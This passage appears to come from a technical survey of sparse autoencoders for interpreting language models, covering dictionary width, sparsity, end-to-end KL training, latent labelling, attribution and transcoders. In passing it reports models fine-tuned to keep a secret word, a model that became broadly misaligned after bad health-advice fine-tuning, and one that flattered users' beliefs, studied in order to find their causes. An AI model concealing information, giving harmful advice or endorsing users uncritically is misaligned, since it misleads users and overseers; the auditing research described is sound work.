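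Larger target models need wider dictionaries, with more latents, to reach the same error. If a dictionary is too narrow, its latents are all broad, and several distinct concepts share one of them. Too much width leads to dead latents and general latents with odd exceptions. The returns also diminish as width grows. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), as cited by Bussmann and colleagues, doubled the width of an SAE and found that only a third of the latents in the larger one represented anything new. Wider SAEs also need more training tokens. On GPT-2 small, the number needed grows roughly as the width to the power 0.6, so ten times the width takes about four times the data. The usual advice has been to train SAEs of several widths and evaluate each, which takes a lot of compute. Matryoshka SAEs are partly an attempt to avoid this.

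There is no agreed value for L0, but most of the language-model experiments above used between 16 and 128. An L0 that is too low encourages absorption and composite latents such as "red triangle", and *Sparse but Wrong* claims in its title that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features. An L0 that is too high produces latents that fire on a large share of tokens and are hard to describe briefly. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues looked for latents that matched 61 known distinctions, such as positive versus negative sentiment. The matches improved as $k$ rose, then got worse. At $k = 512$, fairly close to the activation's 768 dimensions, the latents by then had little to do with sparse concepts.

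Training data has received the least attention of the four. Most of these teams used general text cut into short passages. The BatchTopK experiments used at most 128 tokens per passage, and Gao and colleagues used 64, which they concede may be too few for GPT-4's most interesting behaviours to appear. Turn-averaged SAEs were trained on chats instead, which are closer to what an auditor reads.

A simple check is to measure the reconstruction error on the transcripts being investigated. If it is much higher there than on fresh text of the kind used in training, the dictionary lacks directions that the target model uses in those transcripts. This is a particular risk when a ready-made SAE is applied to a model that has since been fine-tuned, as in the Taboo experiment. "Smile" was a common word with its own latent, but a concept that the model acquired only during fine-tuning might have none.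 It would then be part of the reconstruction error and wouldn't appear in the list of active latents.

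## Training sparse latents on the model's output

A reconstruction loss doesn't measure how the target model uses an activation. Failing to reconstruct a large component adds more to the squared error than missing a small one, even if later layers use only the small one, so training tends to assign latents to the large one first. Braun and colleagues therefore suspect that ordinary SAEs learn more about the structure of the data than about the model's computation. They train their end-to-end SAE on the model's output instead.

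### A worked example

Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the model's only output is the probability of one word. The model ignores the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 4 to get the word's score, or logit. The logistic function turns the logit into a probability. For the activation (4, 0.5), the logit is 2 and the probability is 0.88.

The SAE has one latent along each coordinate, but it may use only one of them at a time:

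| Latent used | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Probability of the word | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (4, 0) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 0.5) | 16 | 0.88 | 0 |

The KL divergence measures how far the new output distribution is from the original one. For each possible outcome, take the logarithm of the original probability divided by the new one, then average these logarithms using the original probabilities. For the first row, this gives

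$$0.88 \ln\frac{0.88}{0.5} + 0.12 \ln\frac{0.12}{0.5} \approx 0.33 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Training on squared error picks the first latent, although the model's output is then no better than a coin toss. Training on KL divergence picks the second and accepts a squared error of 16.

A larger dictionary could avoid the choice by including a direction for (4, 0.5) itself, but only at the cost of more feature splitting.

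Braun and colleagues found something similar in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. They took the direction along which the activations vary most and replaced each activation's component in that direction with one from an unrelated text, at every position except the first. This barely changed the model's output, with a KL divergence of 0.01, less than for any of the next 29 directions. Yet an ordinary SAE had a cluster of 593 latents that pointed partly away from this direction, while one of the team's end-to-end SAEs had two latents in the same region.

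### The KL loss and the wrong route

The simplest end-to-end loss keeps the sparsity penalty from ordinary training and replaces the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL} + \lambda \,\|f\|_1$$

Here KL measures how much the model's next-token predictions change when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. The loss doesn't compare the two activations themselves, so they can be quite different as long as the predictions match.

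The rebuilt activation may therefore produce the right output through computations the model does not normally use. Suppose the example has a third coordinate that is normally zero. The next layer computes 4 times the second coordinate and 2 times the third, and the layer after that adds the results to get the logit. Rebuilding the activation as (0, 0, 1) then gives a logit of 2, the same as before. The KL loss is zero, but an investigator who reads the latents will wrongly conclude that the model relied on the third coordinate.

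The second loss that Braun and colleagues propose makes this less likely by also comparing the activations at later layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \text{KL} + \lambda \,\|f\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{N - l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{N-1} \big\|\hat{h}^{(k)} - h^{(k)}\big\|^2$$

The SAE is at layer $l$ of a model with $N$ layers, $\hat{h}^{(k)}$ is the activation at a later layer $k$ when the model continues from the rebuilt activation, $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term, and "ds" stands for downstream. In the example, the next layer originally computes (2, 0). The false route gives (0, 2), which has a squared error of 8. Keeping the second coordinate gives (2, 0), so there is no error.

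The loss still has no term for layer $l$ itself, so the SAE can leave out whatever later layers do not use. But a transformer's residual stream carries unused information forward until some layer overwrites it, so the later-layer term also penalises omitting some components that do not affect the output. Braun and colleagues concede that this term may bring back less important features. The weight $\beta$ also needs tuning. They used 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 of GPT-2 small and 0.05 at layer 10.

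### How many latents it saves

The main experiments used the residual stream of GPT-2 small before layers 2, 6 and 10. Each SAE started with 46,080 latents and trained on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. To compare the losses, the team picked SAEs that raised the model's next-token loss by similar amounts: about 0.02 at layer 2, and between 0.12 and 0.15 at layers 6 and 10. (The model's normal loss is 3.14.)

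| Layer | Loss used in training | L0 | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error | 73.5 | 41,000 |
| 2 | KL | 33.4 | 22,000 |
| 2 | KL and later layers | 36.2 | 18,000 |
| 6 | Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 |
| 6 | KL | 27.5 | 22,000 |
| 6 | KL and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 |
| 10 | Squared error | 162.7 | 33,000 |
| 10 | KL | 62.3 | 25,000 |
| 10 | KL and later layers | 70.2 | 25,000 |

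Having about half as many latents per token means much less work for someone reading them one by one. The two SAEs aren't matched exactly, since at layer 10 the one with the later-layer term did slightly more damage than the ordinary one (0.144 against 0.122), so the comparison overstates its advantage a little. The results were similar on TinyStories-1M, a very small model trained on simple stories.

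End-to-end training took two to three and a half times as long as ordinary training. The extra compute did not explain the advantage, because a wider dictionary or twice the data made no noticeable difference to the ordinary SAE. A more serious limitation is that all of these SAEs used the old L1 penalty, so a better ordinary SAE might have narrowed the gap.

To check whether the latents were still readable, the team had GPT-4 Turbo explain about 200 latents per SAE, each from five strongly activating examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used each explanation to predict the latent's activations on other text, and the predictions were scored. At equal L0, latents trained with the later-layer term were no more or less interpretable than ordinary ones at any of the three layers. At equal damage to the output, the latents trained with that term scored higher by 0.08 at layer 2 and 0.10 at layer 6, and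 about the same at layer 10. This advantage probably comes from using fewer latents rather than from the new loss itself, since it disappears at equal L0.

End-to-end dictionaries also seem to split features less. At layer 6, an ordinary SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "posted by", while the end-to-end SAE had latents for "by" in a broad range of contexts. One exception was a group of latents that mostly responded to end-of-text markers, of which the end-to-end SAE had 48 and the ordinary SAE had 2.

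### Evidence that the route changes

SAEs trained only on the KL loss did take a different route, as feared. Their errors at later layers were far larger than those of ordinary SAEs, although the final output was about as good. Adding the later-layer term brought these errors down to almost the same level as those of ordinary SAEs.

Part of the difference is in length. At layer 10, the activations rebuilt by the pure KL version were on average only 15 percent as long as the originals, compared with 91 percent for an ordinary SAE. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so a shortened activation can still give nearly the right output, and the L1 penalty encourages the shortening. This still distorts the computation, because each later layer adds its own update to the shortened vector, and these updates then count for too much. The later-layer term raised the length only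 to 32 percent at this layer. Correcting for length removed much of the error but did not change the ranking of the three methods.

The result on random seeds is more worrying for explanation. Braun and colleagues trained two SAEs with the pure KL loss from different random starts and got quite different latents. Ordinary SAEs and those trained with the later-layer term gave similar latents across seeds. If two dictionaries reproduce the output equally well but contain different concepts, an investigator can't use the output to decide which of them describes the model. This is a strong reason not to use the KL loss on its own.

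### A short fine-tune at the end

End-to-end training takes a lot of compute because each step needs two forward passes and one backward pass through the target model. Ordinary training can stop the target model at the layer of interest, save the activations, shuffle them and reuse them for several SAEs. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) estimated that without these savings, collecting activations could take up to 48 times as much compute when training six SAEs at a middle layer.

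His alternative is to train an ordinary SAE and switch to a combined loss for only the last 25 million tokens, out of 500 million in his main comparison:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \alpha \,\text{KL}\Big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{KL}}$$

Training recalculates the weight $\alpha$ for every batch so that the two losses are equally large. It must be treated as a constant when computing gradients, because otherwise the KL would cancel out. Some scaling is necessary because Karvonen saw the two losses differ by a factor of 50 to 1,000. The total loss also stays at its old size, so a sparsity penalty tuned for the first phase still roughly works in the second.

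The fine-tune closed 20 to 50 percent of the gap in next-token loss between the original model and the model with the SAE inserted. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, in about half the time. With 20 active latents it did worse and had not fully converged. At 160, an ordinary SAE without fine-tuning did about as well as the fully end-to-end one. These were TopK SAEs, so the large advantage that Braun and colleagues found for end-to-end training may have been partly an advantage over L1 training. End-to-end training seems to help most when very few latents can be active.

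Karvonen also tried fine-tuning without the squared error. Next-token loss was virtually the same, but the reconstruction got much worse. Including the squared error therefore keeps the rebuilt activation closer to the original with almost no loss in output quality. This helps guard against reaching the right output through the wrong computation, and it takes less compute than comparing every later layer, though Karvonen did not test whether it works as well.

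It is less clear that the fine-tune finds better concepts. A rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights, which is a very simple change, gave more than half of the benefit. Small adapters placed after the SAE gave about 60 percent of it, and adding them to an already fine-tuned SAE gave almost no further benefit. Karvonen takes this to mean that ordinary SAEs share a simple error that several methods can correct. If so, the fine-tune mostly repairs the output and leaves the dictionary's concepts roughly as they were.

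*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) repairs the output by adjusting the language model instead of the SAE. In Karvonen's comparison, this worked slightly less well than fine-tuning the SAE. It also means that the investigator is explaining the adjusted model rather than the original.

On SAEBench, the benchmark for practical uses of SAEs, the fine-tune had mixed effects. ReLU SAEs got better at detecting concepts with single latents and at changing one fact about an entity while leaving related facts alone, but worse at removing a spurious cue from a classifier. TopK SAEs changed less, and some of their scores moved in the opposite direction. Fully end-to-end SAEs scored notably lower on several measures, including feature absorption, despite a similar next-token loss.

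Karvonen offers two possible explanations for that last result, and his data do not distinguish between them. The SAEs may have learned worse concepts, possibly because end-to-end training can't shuffle tokens from different texts. Or the model's own concepts may be more entangled than the benchmark assumes, so that a faithful dictionary scores badly. The lower scores are a drawback either way, because an investigator can't do much with latents that are faithful but unreadable.

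McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's open collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, use the output loss in this supporting role. They trained their JumpReLU SAEs on squared error and then fine-tuned "a select few" end to end. Their loss adds a setting $\beta$ for the relative weight of the KL term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \alpha \beta \,\text{KL}}{1 + \beta}$$

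With $\beta = 1$ this is Karvonen's loss, and with $\beta = 0$ it is ordinary training.

### Squared error and KL on the same data

The most direct comparison of the two losses comes from Huang and colleagues' paper on predictive concept decoders (PCDs), which base their explanations on a short list of concepts. The PCD encoder's concepts stopped becoming more interpretable after about 100 million training tokens. A PCD differs from an SAE in three ways: its decoder is a trained language model, it predicts text instead of activations, and it predicts what comes later instead of what is there now. To find out why the concepts stopped improving, the team trained SAEs that differed from the PCD in fewer of these ways.

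The SAEs all read layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same web text. One kind was trained to minimise the squared error of the rebuilt activations. A second was trained to minimise the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the rebuilt activations, measured on the same 16 tokens whose activations were rebuilt. A third used the KL divergence on the next 16 tokens instead, which is closer to what a PCD does. The team trained SAEs with 16 and with 50 active latents.

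The evaluation used two scores. The first was how well a model could predict a latent's activations from a written description, averaged over 400 latents. The second measured coverage of user attributes such as marital status. It was the accuracy of the single latent that best separated two values of an attribute.

With 16 active latents, the PCD did about as well as the SAEs. Increasing the number to 50 helped the squared-error SAEs a lot and the KL SAEs much less. Both kinds of KL SAE levelled off at around 72 million tokens, as the PCD had, and their coverage fell with more data. The squared-error SAEs with 50 active latents kept improving and overtook the PCD. Using a language model as the decoder can't be the cause of the plateau, because the KL SAEs don't have one. Predicting later text can't be the cause either, because the KL SAEs trained on the same tokens levelled off too.

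Huang and colleagues suggest that the KL objective may be too easy. Once a few latents get the predictions nearly right, little error remains to train the others, whereas squared error also trains them to reconstruct the rest of the activation. This would explain both the good results with few latents and the early plateau, but they left the hypothesis for later work. The seed results suggest another possible cause. If many different dictionaries give nearly the same output, the objective does not push further training towards the readable ones.

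The plateau is evidence against training on KL alone, but only weak evidence about a short fine-tune on a combined loss, because these SAEs had neither a later-layer term nor a squared-error term. The largest training run also used only 144 million tokens, while Braun and colleagues used about 400 million. They found that end-to-end SAEs kept improving with more data, with diminishing returns, but they were measuring damage to the output, which can keep falling while the latents become no easier to interpret.

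### Using the output to choose the activations

More recent work brings the output in without putting it into the loss. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, choose a different layer for each token, depending on where the activation matters most for the prediction. For each layer $l$ they compute

$$s_l = \nabla_{h^{(l)}} \log p(\text{next token}) \cdot h^{(l)},$$

which estimates how much the log-probability of the next token would fall if the activation at that layer were zero. They take the layer with the highest score and train one TopK SAE on the activations chosen in this way, with an ordinary reconstruction loss.

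Zeng and colleagues tested this on layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With 64 active latents, replacing the original activations with the rebuilt ones lowered the model's next-token loss by 0.20. An ordinary TopK SAE at layer 11 raised it by 0.10. They think the sparse bottleneck removes parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction.

The method uses the actual next token to choose the layer where it inserts the rebuilt activation, in testing as well as in training. The activation itself depends only on earlier text, as the team points out, but the choice of layer depends on the token being predicted, and this could account for some of the gain. A lower loss also doesn't mean the copy is faithful. If the model predicts text better with the SAE inserted, its predictions have changed, and the SAE may have removed whatever caused its mistakes. An investigator may want to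 explain those mistakes. KL divergence from the original predictions would count such a change as an error, so it is the better test here.

For an audit, the investigator could compute the scores for the token that the target model actually wrote. The method would then pick the layers that mattered most in producing that token.

### What output-based training can leave out

What each method in this section learns depends on the predictions it trains on. Braun and colleagues call a feature functionally important if it helps explain the model's behaviour on the training distribution. A concept that hardly affects predictions on ordinary web text can therefore be missing from the dictionary, even if it matters a lot in rare situations.

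In the Taboo model, for example, the secret word shapes the hints the model gives, so training an SAE on the model's output during the game rewards keeping a latent for that word's role. On general web text, the secret would make little difference to the output, and an SAE trained only on KL could leave it out. Squared error depends less on the choice of text, because it counts whatever is present in the activation, whether or not the model is using it at that moment.

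So the better loss depends on what an investigator wants to find out. Identifying which latents produced a particular reply requires rebuilt activations that preserve the model's predictions, because anything the SAE fails to rebuild is left unexplained. An ordinary SAE with a short combined fine-tune on text like the reply is a sensible choice for this. An SAE trained on squared error is a better starting point for finding information that the model represents but may not be using.

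## From latents to an explanation of one behaviour

For each token, a trained SAE produces a list of active latents identified only by number, such as latent 9936 in the "smile" model. To explain one reply, an investigator has to find out what the latents stand for, which of them influenced the reply, and how they affected one another. The investigator can then test the explanation by changing some of the latents and checking whether the reply changes as predicted.

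### Labelling latents from examples

The usual way to label a latent is to run the target model on a large body of text, collect passages in which the latent is active, and ask a language model what they have in common. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released open software for this in 2024. It marks the tokens in each passage where the latent is active. For one latent, the marked phrases were "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", which suggests a label such as "idioms".

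A latent's label depends on which passages the labelling model sees. The strongest activations are the easiest to describe, but EleutherAI found that labels written from these alone were too narrow and fitted weaker activations badly. Sampling passages from the whole range of activation strengths gave better labels.

Researchers score a label by giving it to a second language model along with new passages. In simulation, the kind of test Braun and colleagues used on their end-to-end SAEs, this model predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version that uses five strongly activating passages and five random ones.

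Detection and fuzzing are cheaper tests that require less from the model. In detection, the model judges only whether a passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether those are the tokens that activate the latent. At July 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimated that either test would cost $125 per million latents with GPT-4o mini, compared with $4,700 for simulation.

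Random test passages make it hard to notice when a label is too broad. Suppose a latent is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" fits every activation, but also many cases where the latent is inactive. Few random passages contain "stop", so the label still gets a good score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds harder passages, in which the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. Its protocol also takes the test passages from separate articles and has two language models test each other's labels.

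Different scoring methods can give the same label very different scores. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a latent whose label scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Across latents, the correlation between detection and simulation scores was only about 0.45.

A high score may also reflect how the test was built. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 small latents on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. The site crops each active passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak is nearly always the ninth token. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where guessing gives 0.5. The language models given the labels reached 0.838.

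Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, because the site does not store them. Drawing the marks on inactive passages at random instead lowered the rule's accuracy to 0.880. There was little sign that the language models had used the shortcut, though only 16 items per model could reveal it. Repeating the test with the labels shuffled among latents is a sensible precaution. On passages cut at random points, one scoring model's simulations correlated with the true strengths at 0.331 when it had the right labels and at 0.013 when it had shuffled ones, so the right labels did carry information.

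### What a label score measures

Paulo and Belrose (2026), who had helped develop the standard pipeline, raise a more basic objection in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. A low score may mean that the latent has no clear meaning, or that the labelling model was given too few examples or a poor prompt, or could not fit the pattern into one sentence. Researchers who use label scores to compare SAEs are therefore partly comparing labelling methods.

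Their alternative, intruder detection, needs no label. A person or a language model sees five passages, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. If people can do this reliably, the latent follows a pattern they can recognise, even if they can't put it into words.

The two researchers did the task themselves for 105 latents from SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the latents and below 30 percent on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs, so a language model can stand in for the human judge. The human scores also correlated fairly well with fuzzing scores (0.77), but much less with detection scores (0.48).

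This is a better way to compare SAEs, but an investigator who wants to explain a reply still needs labels. They can use intruder detection to find which latents are worth labelling.

Some latents have a clear role that neither method will find, because the role lies in what they do to the output. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent in the small model Pythia that was active on unrelated function words and punctuation marks, but promoted tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself". Nobody could have guessed the correct label, "promotes feminine pronouns", just from the passages where the latent was active.

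People make this kind of mistake too. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at first took one latent to stand for sums ending in 5, because of the numbers that came next in the text where it was active. It actually stood for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They were able to find the error because they could run the model on every two-digit addition problem. No equally complete test exists for a latent that seems to stand for, say, reluctance to answer.

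### Labelling from the direction itself

A language model can also label a latent from its direction, without any passages. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) add the direction to a language model's activations at one layer while the model processes a fixed request for an explanation. They fine-tune the later layers to produce the label. They take the training labels from Neuronpedia and use a language model to filter out vague or poorly supported ones.

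The best version was Gemma 3 27B fine-tuned on 48,000 labels, with the direction added at layer 16. A judge model found that its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3 percent of the latents not seen in training. Agreement was 56.1 percent on latents that passed a stricter filter, and 80.5 percent on the low-numbered latents among these, which the SAE's Matryoshka training tends to make more general. Without fine-tuning, the same model's labels agreed 1 to 3 percent of the time. At layer 53, agreement fell to between 25 and 52 percent, even with 24,000 labels.

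Meng and colleagues point out that agreement does not show that a label is correct. Their training labels describe strongly activating passages, so the verbalizer can fail where those labels do, including on latents that are defined by their effect on the output. The test sets also contain only latents that already had a good label, but a new method would be most useful for the others. Disagreement doesn't always mean that the verbalizer is wrong, either. For a latent whose strongest activation was always on the word "forever", the verbalizer's label was "forever" and Neuronpedia's was "lasting, enduring, eternal states".

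The verbalizer's main advantage is speed. Once trained, it needs no new run over a large body of text, and it also worked on a second SAE for the same layer without retraining. An investigator can use it for first labels, then check those labels against passages for the few latents that turn out to matter.

### Which latents mattered for this output

A latent can be strongly active without affecting the reply. The direct way to measure its effect is to replace its part of the activation with its average value on ordinary text, run the rest of the model again, and see how much less likely the reply becomes. Testing two million latents this way would take two million runs.

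Attribution estimates all of these effects at once. Let $L$ be the loss on the reply, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability. Let $g$ be the gradient of $L$ with respect to the activation $h$, and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. The attribution of latent $i$, with direction $d_i$, is

$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((h - \bar{h}) \cdot d_i\big).$$

The first factor measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change along the latent's direction. The second measures how far the activation lies from average along that direction. A latent gets a high score only if both are large. One backward pass through the model gives $g$, after which scoring each latent takes only a few multiplications. Some researchers have also trained language models to predict such effects.

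Suppose that two latents with directions at right angles have strengths $f_1 = 5$ and $f_2 = 1$, and that both average zero on ordinary text. The logit of the next word is

$$z = 0.1 f_1 + 2 f_2 - 2.5 = 0,$$

so the word has a probability of 0.5. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is the probability minus one, or $-0.5$. The attributions are

$$\delta_1 = 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 5 = 0.25, \qquad \delta_2 = 0.5 \times 2 \times 1 = 1 .$$

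Actually removing the latents raises the loss by 0.28 and 1.43. The estimates are too low, but their order is correct. Ranking the latents by strength would have put the wrong one first.

Now let $f_2$ be 4 instead of 1. The logit rises to 6 and the probability to 0.998, so the gradient shrinks to $-0.0025$. The attribution of the second latent falls to 0.02, although removing it would raise the loss by 2.12. When the probability is this close to 1, a small change in the latent barely affects the loss. Attribution extrapolates from that small change, so it underestimates the effect of removing the latent.

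Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the baseline and the actual strength, which requires one backward pass per point. At strengths of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the average gradient is $-0.264$, and the estimate becomes $0.264 \times 2 \times 4 = 2.11$.

In real models, attribution estimates can be too low or too high. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) found that simple attribution estimates for SAE latents were generally quite good but sometimes too low, and that integrated gradients improved them significantly. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) looked at connections between larger parts of a model. Its estimates explained only 27 percent of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large as those effects.

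Attribution also depends on the baseline. If the second latent had an average strength of 1 on ordinary text, its attribution in the first case would be zero, because its strength there would be no different from average. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a vision model based on a brain's wiring diagram, found that attribution ranked the important connections highly with any of three baselines, but the sizes of the scores were meaningful only for the baseline used to compute them.

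### OpenAI's study of misaligned replies

OpenAI's interpretability team previously looked for the cause of a model's misbehaviour by comparing the model before and after a harmful fine-tune. They picked out the latents whose activations differed most and steered with each one. Steering requires sampling and grading many replies per latent, so they could test only this shortlist.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, explain why the shortlist was a weak point. Fine-tuning changes many latents unrelated to the misbehaviour, and the latents that cause it may not be among those that change most. The method also needs two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves.

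Their replacement needs only the misbehaving model. They sample it repeatedly to collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without. For each latent, they compute the attribution for both replies, subtract one from the other, and average over prompts and tokens. Whatever the two replies have in common, such as their topic, should largely cancel out.

The method computes attribution on the prompt tokens, whose activations are the same whichever reply follows, so the difference in attribution between replies comes entirely from the gradients. The method finds latents that are active in the prompt and push the model towards the bad reply, but it cannot find latents that first become active during the reply.

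In one case, the team had fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate health information, and the model then also behaved badly on unrelated subjects. They used 35 pairs of replies to select the 100 latents with the largest attribution difference. The tokens closest to these latents' directions included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hacker". In the other case, the team used 148 pairs to study a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have.

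They then steered with each latent on the list, subtracting it in the misbehaving model to see whether the behaviour became rarer and adding it in a separate, well-behaved model to see whether the behaviour appeared. GPT-5 graded the replies. They compared these latents, which were chosen by attribution, with 100 chosen by activation difference. In both cases and both directions, more of the latents chosen by attribution had an effect, and their average effect was larger.

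The same latent ranked first by attribution in both cases. Adding it to the well-behaved models increased misalignment by 53 percent and unwanted endorsement by 40 percent, more than any other latent on either list. GPT-5 described it as long-form political argumentation when given the passages that activated it most strongly, and as provocative, aggressive and incendiary when given replies produced by steering with it. The researchers called it the "provocative" latent. A label based only on the passages would have made its role in giving bad advice hard to understand, so it is worth using more than one labelling method.

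Selecting latents by attribution and testing them by steering gives much stronger evidence than either step alone, but it doesn't show what happens between the latent and the reply. Provocative writing and bad advice may share a cause in the model, or one may lead to the other.

### Linking latents across layers

An SAE describes the activation at one point in the model. It does not show how the latents at one layer produce those at the next, because the block of neurons in between, known as the MLP, applies a nonlinear function to its input. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts the MLP's output from its input, instead of reconstructing its own input as an SAE does. Transcoder latents don't seem to be harder to interpret than SAE latents. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports higher detection and fuzzing scores for transcoder latents on models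 from the Pythia, Llama and Gemma families.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If $f^{(k)}$ holds the latent strengths at layer $k$, the prediction for the MLP output at layer $l$ is

$$\hat{y}^{(l)} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{(k \to l)} f^{(k)} .$$

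Cross-layer transcoders shorten the explanation. In a per-layer transcoder trace of how a model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path ran through seven Copenhagen latents in a row, which the cross-layer version replaced with a single step. The shorter path could be misleading, because the original model may really work through those layers one at a time.

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer model and a transcoder with 10 million latents, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50 percent of a test set, which excluded words that the original model predicted incorrectly or with very high confidence. An explanation of the replacement model would therefore often explain a different output from the original model's.

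To get around this, the team builds a local replacement model for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at their values in the original model, and at every layer they add an error term equal to what the transcoder missed. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but only because of the error terms.

With these parts fixed, the effect of one latent on another is a simple product. If latent $s$ has strength $f_s$ and the connection to latent $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, its contribution is

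$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

and the contributions to $t$ add up to its input before the threshold. An attribution graph draws every active latent, input token, error term and likely output as a node, with these contributions as the edges. Suppose a "Texas" latent receives 3 from a "Dallas" latent, 1 from a "state" latent and 2 from error terms. Then a third of its input has no explanation, because nothing in the graph leads into an error term.

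A full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning the weakest typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. Researchers then group similar latents by hand. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one set of paths that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. The two sets then combined to give 95.

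Other graphs leave out the step of most interest. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder performs worst on unusual prompts like this, which are the ones a safety investigator is likely to care about. In the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the answer "B" was linked to latents that are active after option B. The graph did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

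### Tracing with neurons instead

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption above that an investigator needs a trained dictionary. They argue that earlier comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place. An MLP computes its neurons' values and then mixes them to produce its output. Many studies used the mixed output as their "neuron" baseline, but the values before mixing are the natural units because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

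They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The measure $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two verbs. A circuit $C$ is a set of units that keep their values while all others take their average. Its faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ the model with every unit averaged. A perfect circuit scores 1. Completeness uses the same formula with the circuit averaged and everything else left alone, and should come out at 0.

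With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE latents. The team then switched to an attribution method called RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear around the given input and needs one backward pass instead of the ten they used for integrated gradients. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the neuron circuits were no longer larger than the SAE circuits.

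They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used attribution to select 257 neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Anthropic had found the same groups in a different model using cross-layer transcoders. On most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

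This weakens one argument for SAEs, that only a learned dictionary gives small circuits. Using neurons requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error. But a small circuit isn't necessarily readable. The researchers chose 23 neurons out of 257 because they had clear descriptions, and they concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Ameisen and colleagues found their transcoder latents more interpretable than neurons, although they compared them with neurons above a set strength, not with neurons from circuits found by attribution.

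Agreement and state capitals are also simple behaviours. For now, the result is a good reason to try neurons first when tracing a circuit, and to expect anyone proposing a new dictionary to compare it with neurons. It provides little evidence about other uses of SAEs, such as listing what a residual stream vector contains when nobody knows what to look for.

### Testing by ablation and steering

An explanation at this stage can be wrong in several ways:

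| Step | What can go wrong | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | The label fits only the strongest passages, or fits many latents equally well | Test it on weak activations and on passages that activate similar latents |
| Labelling | The latent's role lies in its effect on the output | Look at the tokens it promotes, and steer with it |
| Attribution | The model is so sure of its output that the gradient vanishes | Use integrated gradients |
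| Attribution | The baseline hides a latent that is always active | Repeat with a different baseline |
| Graph | The important step is in an error term or in the attention patterns | Measure how much influence comes from error terms |
| Graph | What matters is that a latent is inactive | Compare with a similar prompt that activates it |

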